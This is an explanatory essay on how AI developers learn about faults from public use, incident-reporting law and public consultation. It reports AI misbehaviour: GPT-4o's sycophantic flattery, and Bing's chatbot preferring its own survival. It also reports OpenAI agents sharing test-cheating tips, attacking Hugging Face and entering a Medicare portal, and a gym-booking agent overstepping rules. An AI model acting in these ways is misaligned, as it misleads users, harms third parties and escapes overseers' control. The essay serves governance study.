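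The rule is reliable only if the test conversations resemble real ones and testers recognise every failure they see. Otherwise, the true failure rate can be higher than the bound.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to estimate risks across a much larger set of queries. Evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Evaluators usually ask each question once and record whether the model misbehaves. But a model's answers vary, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. The researchers measured that chance, *p*, for each question and converted it into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). For the highest scores, they found that if one question in *n* scores above *ψ*, then log(1/*n*) is approximately a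 linear function, *aψ* + *b*. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings they tried for the worst question, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

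So developers can anticipate some rare faults without exposing the public to them, but only faults that somebody has thought of and can recognise automatically. For chlorine gas, the researchers could check whether an answer mentioned bleach.

Finding faults through public use doesn't require a list, but it does require people to report what they see. Suppose that one in 100 people who encounter the one-in-a-million fault reports it. OpenAI would then receive about five reports a week, among all the other feedback from half a billion people. On average, 100 people would encounter the fault by the time the first report arrived, a number that depends only on how often people report. If the fault were ten times rarer, the first report would take ten times as long to arrive, but about 100 people would still have encountered the fault by then.

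### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also make a fault worse by approving of it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

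OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data.

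Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought that rewarding the answers people liked had probably pushed the model towards agreeing with them, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. It did not claim to know how much each change had contributed.

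The update then went through review. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI called a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

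OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and began the release on Thursday 24 April, completing it the next day. Users complained publicly, and over the weekend OpenAI monitored their comments and how they used the model. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

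Public complaints helped expose the fault that public ratings had helped cause. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Complaints can reveal problems that ratings miss because a user who writes one has often seen several answers and noticed a pattern, perhaps after comparing them with other people's. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is judging a single answer, usually while still enjoying it or being annoyed by it.

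In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its human testers. He was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Even a close observer of the company hadn't known how it used the ratings.

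OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would value hands-on testing more, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model and comment on it in an "alpha" phase before release. These changes address the failure quite well. Most of them improve what OpenAI does before release, which suggests it could have caught this fault without exposing hundreds of millions of people to it.

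The case is still good evidence that public use can reveal a fault that a developer's tests missed, and that a developer can respond within days. But this fault was easy to see because it affected many conversations at once, people could recognise it without special knowledge, and screenshots were funny enough to share. A smaller shift towards flattery might have passed the same tests without annoying anyone. Users also wanted different things from the model, since many of them protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether that August.

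### When people approve of what harms them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler version of the same problem in Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They analysed 1.5 million conversations, using a tool that summarises patterns without showing researchers the users' own words. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs about reality, hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot or act against their own values. They described such conversations as having potential for "disempowerment".

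Severe cases were rare. The most common, a potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At 500 million conversations a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 500,000 cases a week. The risk was greatest in personal subjects such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a person it had never met "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote whole romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

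In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. Some users who sent messages that Claude had written later regretted it and said the words hadn't been their own. A rating given at the time can't record regret that comes a week later. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies a reward signal during training. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

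The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a chatbot, as they might to a doctor or a priest, and might not regret it. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterward. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a person over months of use, when they expected harms to build up. The problem seemed to become more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who rate conversations may have changed over that year, and the researchers did not claim to know the cause.

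An outsider could not have done this study without Anthropic's records. Studies like this provide the most informative kind of evidence about effects on users, and a developer can decide whether anyone gets to do them.

### The consent objection

Developers learn about faults in this way only after someone has encountered them. OpenAI found out about GPT-4o's flattery because people had already asked the model for advice. Critics of iterative deployment object that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment.

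In *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, Mims (2023) interviewed Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, two weeks after Microsoft began offering a chatbot in its Bing search engine. More than a million people in 169 countries already had access, and the chatbot had told one user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that showing the world such tools early, "while still somewhat broken", was critical for getting enough input to improve them. Kidd likened this to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer, which people would learn only after some of them had the disease.

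Kidd's comparison depends on the harm being hard to reverse, and her research on how people acquire knowledge suggests that it might be. People learning about something new seem to form a lasting opinion within a short period. If a chatbot confidently misinforms them during that time, correcting the chatbot later won't necessarily change their minds. Microsoft responded quickly to the strange conversations by limiting them to six questions, but the limit could not change what people already believed.

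People can't easily avoid drinking water, whereas most chatbot users choose to use one, and many know that it makes mistakes. But non-users haven't made that choice, and choosing a chatbot doesn't mean choosing later changes to its model. Someone who was happy with ChatGPT in March 2025 hadn't chosen the model that replaced it in April. OpenAI didn't announce that change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

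The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared AI with medicine in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. No drug company could announce plans to deal with a drug's known safety problems by gradually selling it to more people. It first has to test the drug on volunteers who have given informed consent, and show that it is safe and effective. Mizrahi wanted AI developers to carry the same burden of proof.

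The comparison with medicine supports Mizrahi's argument about consent, but it also supports his opponents' argument about learning from use. By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug without a particular side effect can't rule out that the effect occurs in one patient in 1,000. This is one reason studies continue after a drug goes on sale, as Mizrahi notes. Medical researchers also learn some things from public use, but they do so after a controlled trial, with doctors watching for side effects.

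Research on people has had formal safeguards since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi medical experiments. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of experimentation without such safeguards. She traces the practice to the software industry's habit of keeping products in "continual beta", where companies are always testing them on users. She also thinks the effects of an experiment can extend beyond one visible group of people. For example, when lawyers file documents with citations that a chatbot invented, the courts and the other side have to deal with them too.

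### Van de Poel's conditions

Almost no new technology could meet a standard of individual consent. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) gives three reasons. Often nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring each person's agreement would let one person veto something that greatly benefits everyone else. And consent has to be informed, but when a technology is new, the necessary information doesn't exist yet.

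Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. He thinks that introducing such a technology is a social experiment and needs ethical limits. To set those limits, he sorted the rules from three codes for research on human subjects under four principles from medical ethics, then adapted them to technology, arriving at sixteen conditions.

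| Principle | What van de Poel asks for |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors the risks while respecting privacy. The people in charge can and will change or stop the experiment. They contain risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible to avoid lock-in, and avoid undermining society's resilience. |
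| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | Subjects have information about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims get compensation. |

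Van de Poel intended each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist, and he expected people to revise the conditions with experience. He relies on approval by a democratic body instead of individual consent. He adds the right to withdraw and the conditions about justice because a majority might sacrifice a minority.

The GPT-4o update did well on some of these conditions. OpenAI monitored it and reversed it quickly. It had also tried the update on a small group first, but expanded it to everyone within two days. It did badly on information, since users did not know that the model had changed, and no outside body had approved the release. OpenAI restored the earlier version but could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice. Perhaps the clearest failure was on the first condition, because OpenAI had another reasonable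 way to learn about the risk. Its testers were uneasy, and it could have written a test for sycophancy before release.

In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg, van de Poel and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the conditions into something an ethics committee could use. They propose that researchers first ask the people affected what they expect, then test a prototype in a controlled setting, and only then move to ordinary classrooms. The more a system does without the teacher, the stricter the procedure. Once a teacher starts handing over control, researchers would have to ask pupils about problems rather than wait for complaints.

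Van de Poel's approach looks workable for a trial in a school, where a university researcher usually needs an ethics committee's approval and can drop a product that harms pupils. A company updating its own chatbot needs no such approval and earns money from the product during the experiment. Someone would have to give van de Poel's democratic bodies the power to refuse such an experiment.

### What it costs to wait

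People who defend public testing reply that withholding a system also does harm. If a chatbot would help a thousand people understand a diagnosis and mislead one, delaying it protects that one person but denies the others its help. People harmed by a delay are harder to find than people harmed by a fault, because they don't know what they missed. Security specialists who wanted wider access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models were a partial exception.

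Further testing also doesn't remove the need for real use. Van de Poel himself argues that anticipation has limits, because some effects will surprise everyone and people trying to predict the future tend to focus on thrilling but unlikely scenarios. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Mims that he expected a lot of harm from chatbots, and that it was better for people to know it was coming. Microsoft's reason for haste was that less responsible companies might otherwise move first.

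When a release is delayed, users lose whatever benefit the new system would have had over what they already have. The size of that loss varies a great deal. For the GPT-4o update it would have been tiny. Had OpenAI waited a month to investigate its testers' unease, users would have kept a version of GPT-4o that most of them were content with. The loss would be much larger for a tool that could diagnose a disease where there are no doctors.

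The need for real use also leaves open how many people have to be exposed and whether they should know about it. A one-in-a-million fault has a 95% chance of appearing in three million conversations, which is 0.6% of a week's use in the ChatGPT example. If only one person in 100 reports it, the developer needs 300 million conversations, or 60% of the week's use, for the same chance of hearing about it. If one in ten reports it, the developer needs 30 million. On average, about ten people will then have encountered the fault by the first report, instead of 100. Better feedback forms and testers who know what they are looking for would therefore reduce the number of people harmed before the developer learns of a fault.

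A developer could find many of those conversations among informed volunteers, as OpenAI proposed to do with its alpha phase. This would answer much of the consent objection for users, though not for the people around them. But volunteers are probably more confident and better informed than average. Someone in a mental health crisis, who may be in most danger from a flattering chatbot, is unlikely to sign up for a trial, and under van de Poel's conditions developers would have good reason to turn them away. Leaving vulnerable people out would make the trial fairer to them, but developers would learn very little about how the system treats them.

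## Where reports of harm can be collected

Someone in a mental health crisis probably won't fill in a chatbot's feedback form, but their doctor may notice that the chatbot has made them worse. The doctor's report will only help if it reaches someone who can act on it, which is the third premise of iterative deployment. Developers accept such reports. OpenAI, for example, has a form for unwanted model behaviour and pays people who find security flaws, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). But a developer mainly sees complaints about its own products.

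Suppose three doctors each see a patient whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged, and each chatbot comes from a different company. If each doctor writes to the chatbot's company, each company gets one letter and can reasonably treat it as an isolated case. A body that received all three letters could ask whether the companies' training methods share a flaw. It could also keep the letters after the companies had retired those models and, if it had the legal power, make the companies answer questions.

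OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why that power matters. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) describes how the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) spent about two months sharing tips for cheating on tests on a little-used public website. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had already asked OpenAI about incidents like its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that it had refused to answer. EU law requires companies to report such incidents, and the European Commission had received a report about the wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the press found out. OpenAI said in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and it promised a voluntary framework of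 its own.

### Laws and databases

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some developers to report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same in 2027. Anyone can read and submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a public monitor that gathers news stories automatically. The American entries below follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act. The EU deadlines come from Nolan.

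| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who reads it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | 15 days, or two days for the most severe | The EU's AI Office | The Commission confirmed one report when journalists asked |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
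| RAISE Act | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred, or 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | Harms and near misses involving AI | None | The database's editors | Every entry |
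| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Incidents, and hazards that could have caused harm | None | Software sorts the stories | Every entry |

The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 will also require providers of those systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

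The American definition is much narrower. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

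A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but most of the incidents they would want to report do not qualify. Wrong dosing advice from a chatbot would not qualify, even if it killed the patient. The flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would not qualify either, however many people it misled, because its harms would be spread over thousands of separate conversations. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that California had also left out disinformation and discrimination. Only the fourth kind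 of event can qualify without anyone being harmed, and an outsider is unlikely to notice it.

California's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a member of the public who sends one has no guarantee that anyone will read it. The form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A user probably won't know the last two answers. New York copied these rules almost word for word.

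New York set a shorter deadline than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislators won the 72-hour limit and a "reasonable belief" test in exchange for weakening much of the rest. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (IRMI). The change in the test may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company that must report only what it has established can delay its report by investigating slowly.

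Both states can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The reporting rules in SB 53 contain no explicit power to question a developer or delay its next release. New York does require each large developer to name a contact for inquiries from the new office, and the developers together fund the office.

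Neither state publishes individual reports, which are exempt from public records laws. California's legislators argued that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report describing an unfixed security flaw, but the exemption also covers reports about flaws that developers fixed long ago.

It is also too early to judge these laws by the number of reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that links to California's reporting portal, does not give a total, and the first annual summary covers the period up to 2027. New York's duty has not begun, and the only report the Commission has confirmed in the wiki case is OpenAI's. Older schemes do publish totals. Businesses and government reported 1,113 data breaches under Australia's privacy rules in 2024, up from 893 the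 year before, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

The two public collections have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The AI Incident Database's entry on a data breach at a New South Wales agency lists the system involved, the companies alleged to be responsible and the people alleged to be harmed. It also records that the agency told the state's privacy commissioner and issued new guidance to staff, so readers can see how the agency responded. But the database can't compel anyone to supply facts, and its entries often use words like "alleged" and "reportedly".

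The OECD monitor includes faults that didn't hurt anyone. The OECD's entry *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) covers a flaw that security researchers found and OpenAI repaired. It has an AI-written summary, an explanation of why the event qualifies, and a warning that none of this is the OECD's official view. Because the monitor relies on the press, it misses anything that journalists don't report. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) draws on the OECD's own analysis to argue that media reports can serve as an early warning but don't fully measure harm, since media attention to different subjects varies a lot over time.

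### Side effects and near misses

Medicine has had a better system for decades. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, several countries began collecting "spontaneous reports" of suspected harm from drugs. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient sends a short report to the national regulator, and patients can now report too. Neither has to prove that the drug caused the harm or that the harm passed some threshold. Manufacturers generally have to pass on reports they receive, so the regulator has one collection covering every company's drugs. It can also demand more information, change a warning label or take a drug off the market.

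Aviation also has a way to learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. A pilot who misheard an instruction and nearly flew into another aircraft's path can describe what happened, and NASA removes the details that identify the pilot before adding the report to a public database. NASA can't punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

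The aviation system publishes mistakes so that other crews can learn from them, but hides who made them. California and New York keep both confidential until the yearly summary, which will be too general to help another developer find the same fault in its own model. For instance, a summary could reveal that four models deceived their developers, but an engineer would need to know what the models did.

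Employees who watch models during training and testing are the AI industry's equivalent of pilots. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's response. These protections are for whistleblowers, who accuse their employer of something. An engineer who wanted to report a near miss that was nobody's fault would need something closer to NASA's system.

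Authorities can also publish lessons from an incident without waiting for a formal report. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant asked to book gym classes had booked further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about it the next day and linked it to its advice on using AI agents. Nobody was badly hurt, and the case would not have interested California's office, but it was an early example of an agent taking a shortcut that its user hadn't approved and that the agent could not reverse.

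### What a pile of reports can reveal

Drug regulators receive far more reports than they can investigate, so they use simple statistics to decide which to look at first. One is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of reports about one product that mention a problem with the share for all other products.

| | Reports of reinforced delusions | Reports of anything else | All reports |
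|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ratio is

(*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*c* / (*c* + *d*)) = (40 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4.

The share of reports that involve delusions is four times as high for this chatbot as for the others. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 2.8 to 5.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A drug regulator would normally investigate a ratio above 2 if it was based on at least a few reports.

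But the ratio doesn't show that this chatbot is four times as dangerous. Its denominators are numbers of reports, and calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people who used each product. Suppose that this chatbot has 200 million users and the others have 100 million between them. The regulator would have 0.2 reports of delusions per million users for this chatbot and one per million for the others. This chatbot's ratio would be high only because its users rarely complained about anything else.

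Publicity can have a similar effect. If a newspaper story about the chatbot prompted 30 of the 40 reports, the remaining 10 out of 970 would give a ratio of about 1.03, and there would be nothing to investigate. The ratio can also hide a problem, because if every chatbot encouraged delusions equally often, it would be close to 1 however many people were harmed. This weakness is serious when the ratio is used for AI, because companies train their models in similar ways and may well produce the same fault.

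Even with usage data, a regulator would have to estimate how many cases go unreported. Forty reports could mean 4,000 cases or 40,000, depending on whether one case in 100 leads to a report or one in 1,000. Follow-up studies can narrow that range, but they need conversation records as well as usage figures, and the developer has both. A body that collects reports therefore needs the power to demand this data.

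A reporting system needs many reports of ordinary harms. California and New York will never get 1,000 reports about one chatbot if almost nothing counts as a critical safety incident. The AI Incident Database accepts a much wider range of cases, but it can't require a company to disclose how many people use its product. None of these channels collects suspicions freely and then uses legal powers to investigate them, as a drug regulator does.

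### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government learned of the incident on 10 September, 84 days later.

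Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account, gives a fuller timeline. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after the Hugging Face attack. It wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September.

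The agency reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it the following weekend (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable" and announced a taskforce to review the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays within the Australian government.

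On the published facts, probably none of the American reporting duties applied. California's law was in force, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The agent got around the blocks on a government website, but the case falls outside all four of the law's definitions unless the agent also deceived OpenAI to escape the company's own monitoring, in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. New York's law uses the same definitions and had not taken effect. Speaking about OpenAI's earlier incidents, Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

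The European duty is harder to judge, because access to statistical files in Australia doesn't clearly fit any part of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. However, OpenAI did send the Commission a report about the wiki, where the harm was also slight. Australia's data-breach scheme probably didn't apply either. It covers breaches of personal information that could cause serious harm, which is why an earlier leak of government documents, reported in Information Age's *Software dev accidentally leaks Australian govt documents* (2025), qualified. It also places the duty on the organisation that holds the information, which here would have been Services Australia. So OpenAI seems to have been free to choose when to tell the government and whom to tell.

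If OpenAI discovered the incident on 15 August, a reporting duty with California's deadline would have required a report by 30 August, 11 days before the email. New York's deadline would have required one by 18 August, 23 days before the email. Both states let a developer file an early report and amend it later, so an unfinished investigation would not have been an excuse for waiting. But about 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. Shortening it would require developers to monitor their agents better or website owners to detect intrusions themselves. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed this intrusion.

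A duty to report doesn't guarantee a prompt report either. Services Australia must report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but it was often slower with its own breaches than OpenAI was with this one. An audit found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 serious breaches 50 or more days after becoming aware of them (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*).

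The case also shows why it matters who receives a report. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident to California, the Australian government might not have heard about it. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page now has an entry on the case, dated 18 June, but a database of published reports could not have alerted anyone while only OpenAI knew about the incident.

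### How 24 countries compare

Most governments have less than California does. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. The conference is based in Beijing. Chinese institutions wrote most of the report and contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, though one of the project's two leaders was a researcher at the University of Cambridge. The report places each country in one of five tiers for each indicator and counts the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". It does not combine the results into a ranking.

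Only six of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for reporting incidents and near misses. These tiers required an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of having received or handled a specific incident since 2024. The highest tier also required arrangements for sharing the information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents listed in public databases. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, so governments seem more willing to monitor risks than to require anyone to report incidents. Only seven had stable arrangements for warning other countries and practising a joint response, which OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have tested.

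Another indicator covers public participation, and nearly 40% of the countries reached its top two tiers. Its criteria include whether a government has explained how it handled public comments on AI policy and whether people can complain to an official body about AI. A government that has held a consultation needs to meet only one of these to reach the second tier, so it can qualify by setting up a complaints channel without ever explaining what it did with the comments.

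These results are a much better measure of whether arrangements exist than of how good they are. The assessors counted state laws as well as national ones. They recorded a "no" when they couldn't find evidence, so countries that publish little may look worse than they are. A high tier also doesn't mean officials read reports promptly. In September 2026, the message took five days to get from Australia's inbox to its cybersecurity agency.

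### What testing institutes could do with reports

People with technical skill have to check whether a report of harm is correct, and several governments already employ such people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models, and in December 2025 it published findings from tests of more than 30 systems. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety.

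To investigate the invented chatbot with a reporting ratio of 4, an institute could write 1,000 test conversations in which a user describes a growing delusion, run them on every major chatbot, and count how often each one encourages the delusion. If the suspect chatbot did so 60 times and the others about 15 times each, that would be good evidence of a real difference, because usage and publicity can't affect a test in which every model gets the same conversations. If they all did so 60 times, the institute would have found a shared fault that the ratio didn't show. It could then show the developers the failures, repeat the test after they made changes, and reuse it on future models.

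The same approach would work for agents. After the Medicare case, an institute could have built an offline copy of a government website and tested whether other companies' agents respected its access limits. OpenAI had a strong reason to run such a test on its own models, but only an outside body was likely to run it on every company's.

Institutes can already test any model that is on sale. For unreleased models and records of what happened during training, they usually depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI described its 2024 agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited researchers from the non-profit organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but it set the terms, giving them a few days at its offices and letting them examine roughly one week of events. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told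 Nolan that such groups have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing their access. A government institute is less vulnerable to this pressure than a charity, but it would still have to be careful with a company that could stop cooperating.

One solution is to divide the work as aviation does. A regulator with legal powers would receive the compulsory reports and demand missing data, while the institute, like NASA, would study the reports and publish its findings without punishing anyone. American law already allows part of this. California may send its reports to the federal government, and so to CAISI, after "strongly" considering risks to trade secrets and security. New York may send its reports to other government bodies, but neither state has to send any to CAISI.

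## Asking the public what it wants, and whether anyone acts on the answer

A citizen who thinks chatbots should never give drug doses has no incident to report, so her view is unlikely to count unless somebody asks for it. Governments and AI companies have been asking the public about AI since at least 2022 and have collected plenty of opinions, but decisions that those opinions changed are much harder to find.

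### Four ways of asking

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample that pollsters select or weight to match the population | Nothing beyond the question | Nobody has to do anything with it |
| Open consultation | Anyone who hears about it and writes in | Whatever background paper the organiser publishes | Officials read the comments and may explain their decision |
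| Deliberative forum | A recruited sample, talking in small groups for a few hours or days | Briefing papers, and often answers from experts | The organiser considers it |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot to mirror a population, usually meeting over weeks or months | Evidence from experts and campaigners on different sides | A government may promise a reply, a law or a referendum |

Polls are quick, and a good sample lets pollsters estimate what a whole population thinks. But people answer without learning about the issue first, and the wording of a question can change their answers a lot. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) covers five American polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Polls are also a poor guide to what people want done. Tech Policy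 Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes a public that wants urgent regulation but doesn't agree on how to regulate or whom to trust with it.

An open consultation gets longer and better-informed answers, but only from people who chose to write. If 300 of 400 comments oppose a rule, officials know that 300 people cared enough to object, but they can't infer that three-quarters of the country opposes the rule.

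Deliberative forums and citizens' assemblies try to combine a fair sample with informed opinion. Political theorists call random selection "sortition" and the resulting group a "mini-public". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* explains both terms but argues that mini-publics get too much attention. It favours studying the lasting publics in which people form opinions and hold governments to account, since a mini-public disbands after a limited time.

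A mini-public's authority depends on what its sponsor has promised and whether the sponsor keeps that promise. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion. The government called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron said he would forward the proposals of a 150-member climate convention without filtering them, but he then dropped or weakened many of them. None of the company trials described below had authority like the Irish assembly's.

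### OpenAI's ten experiments

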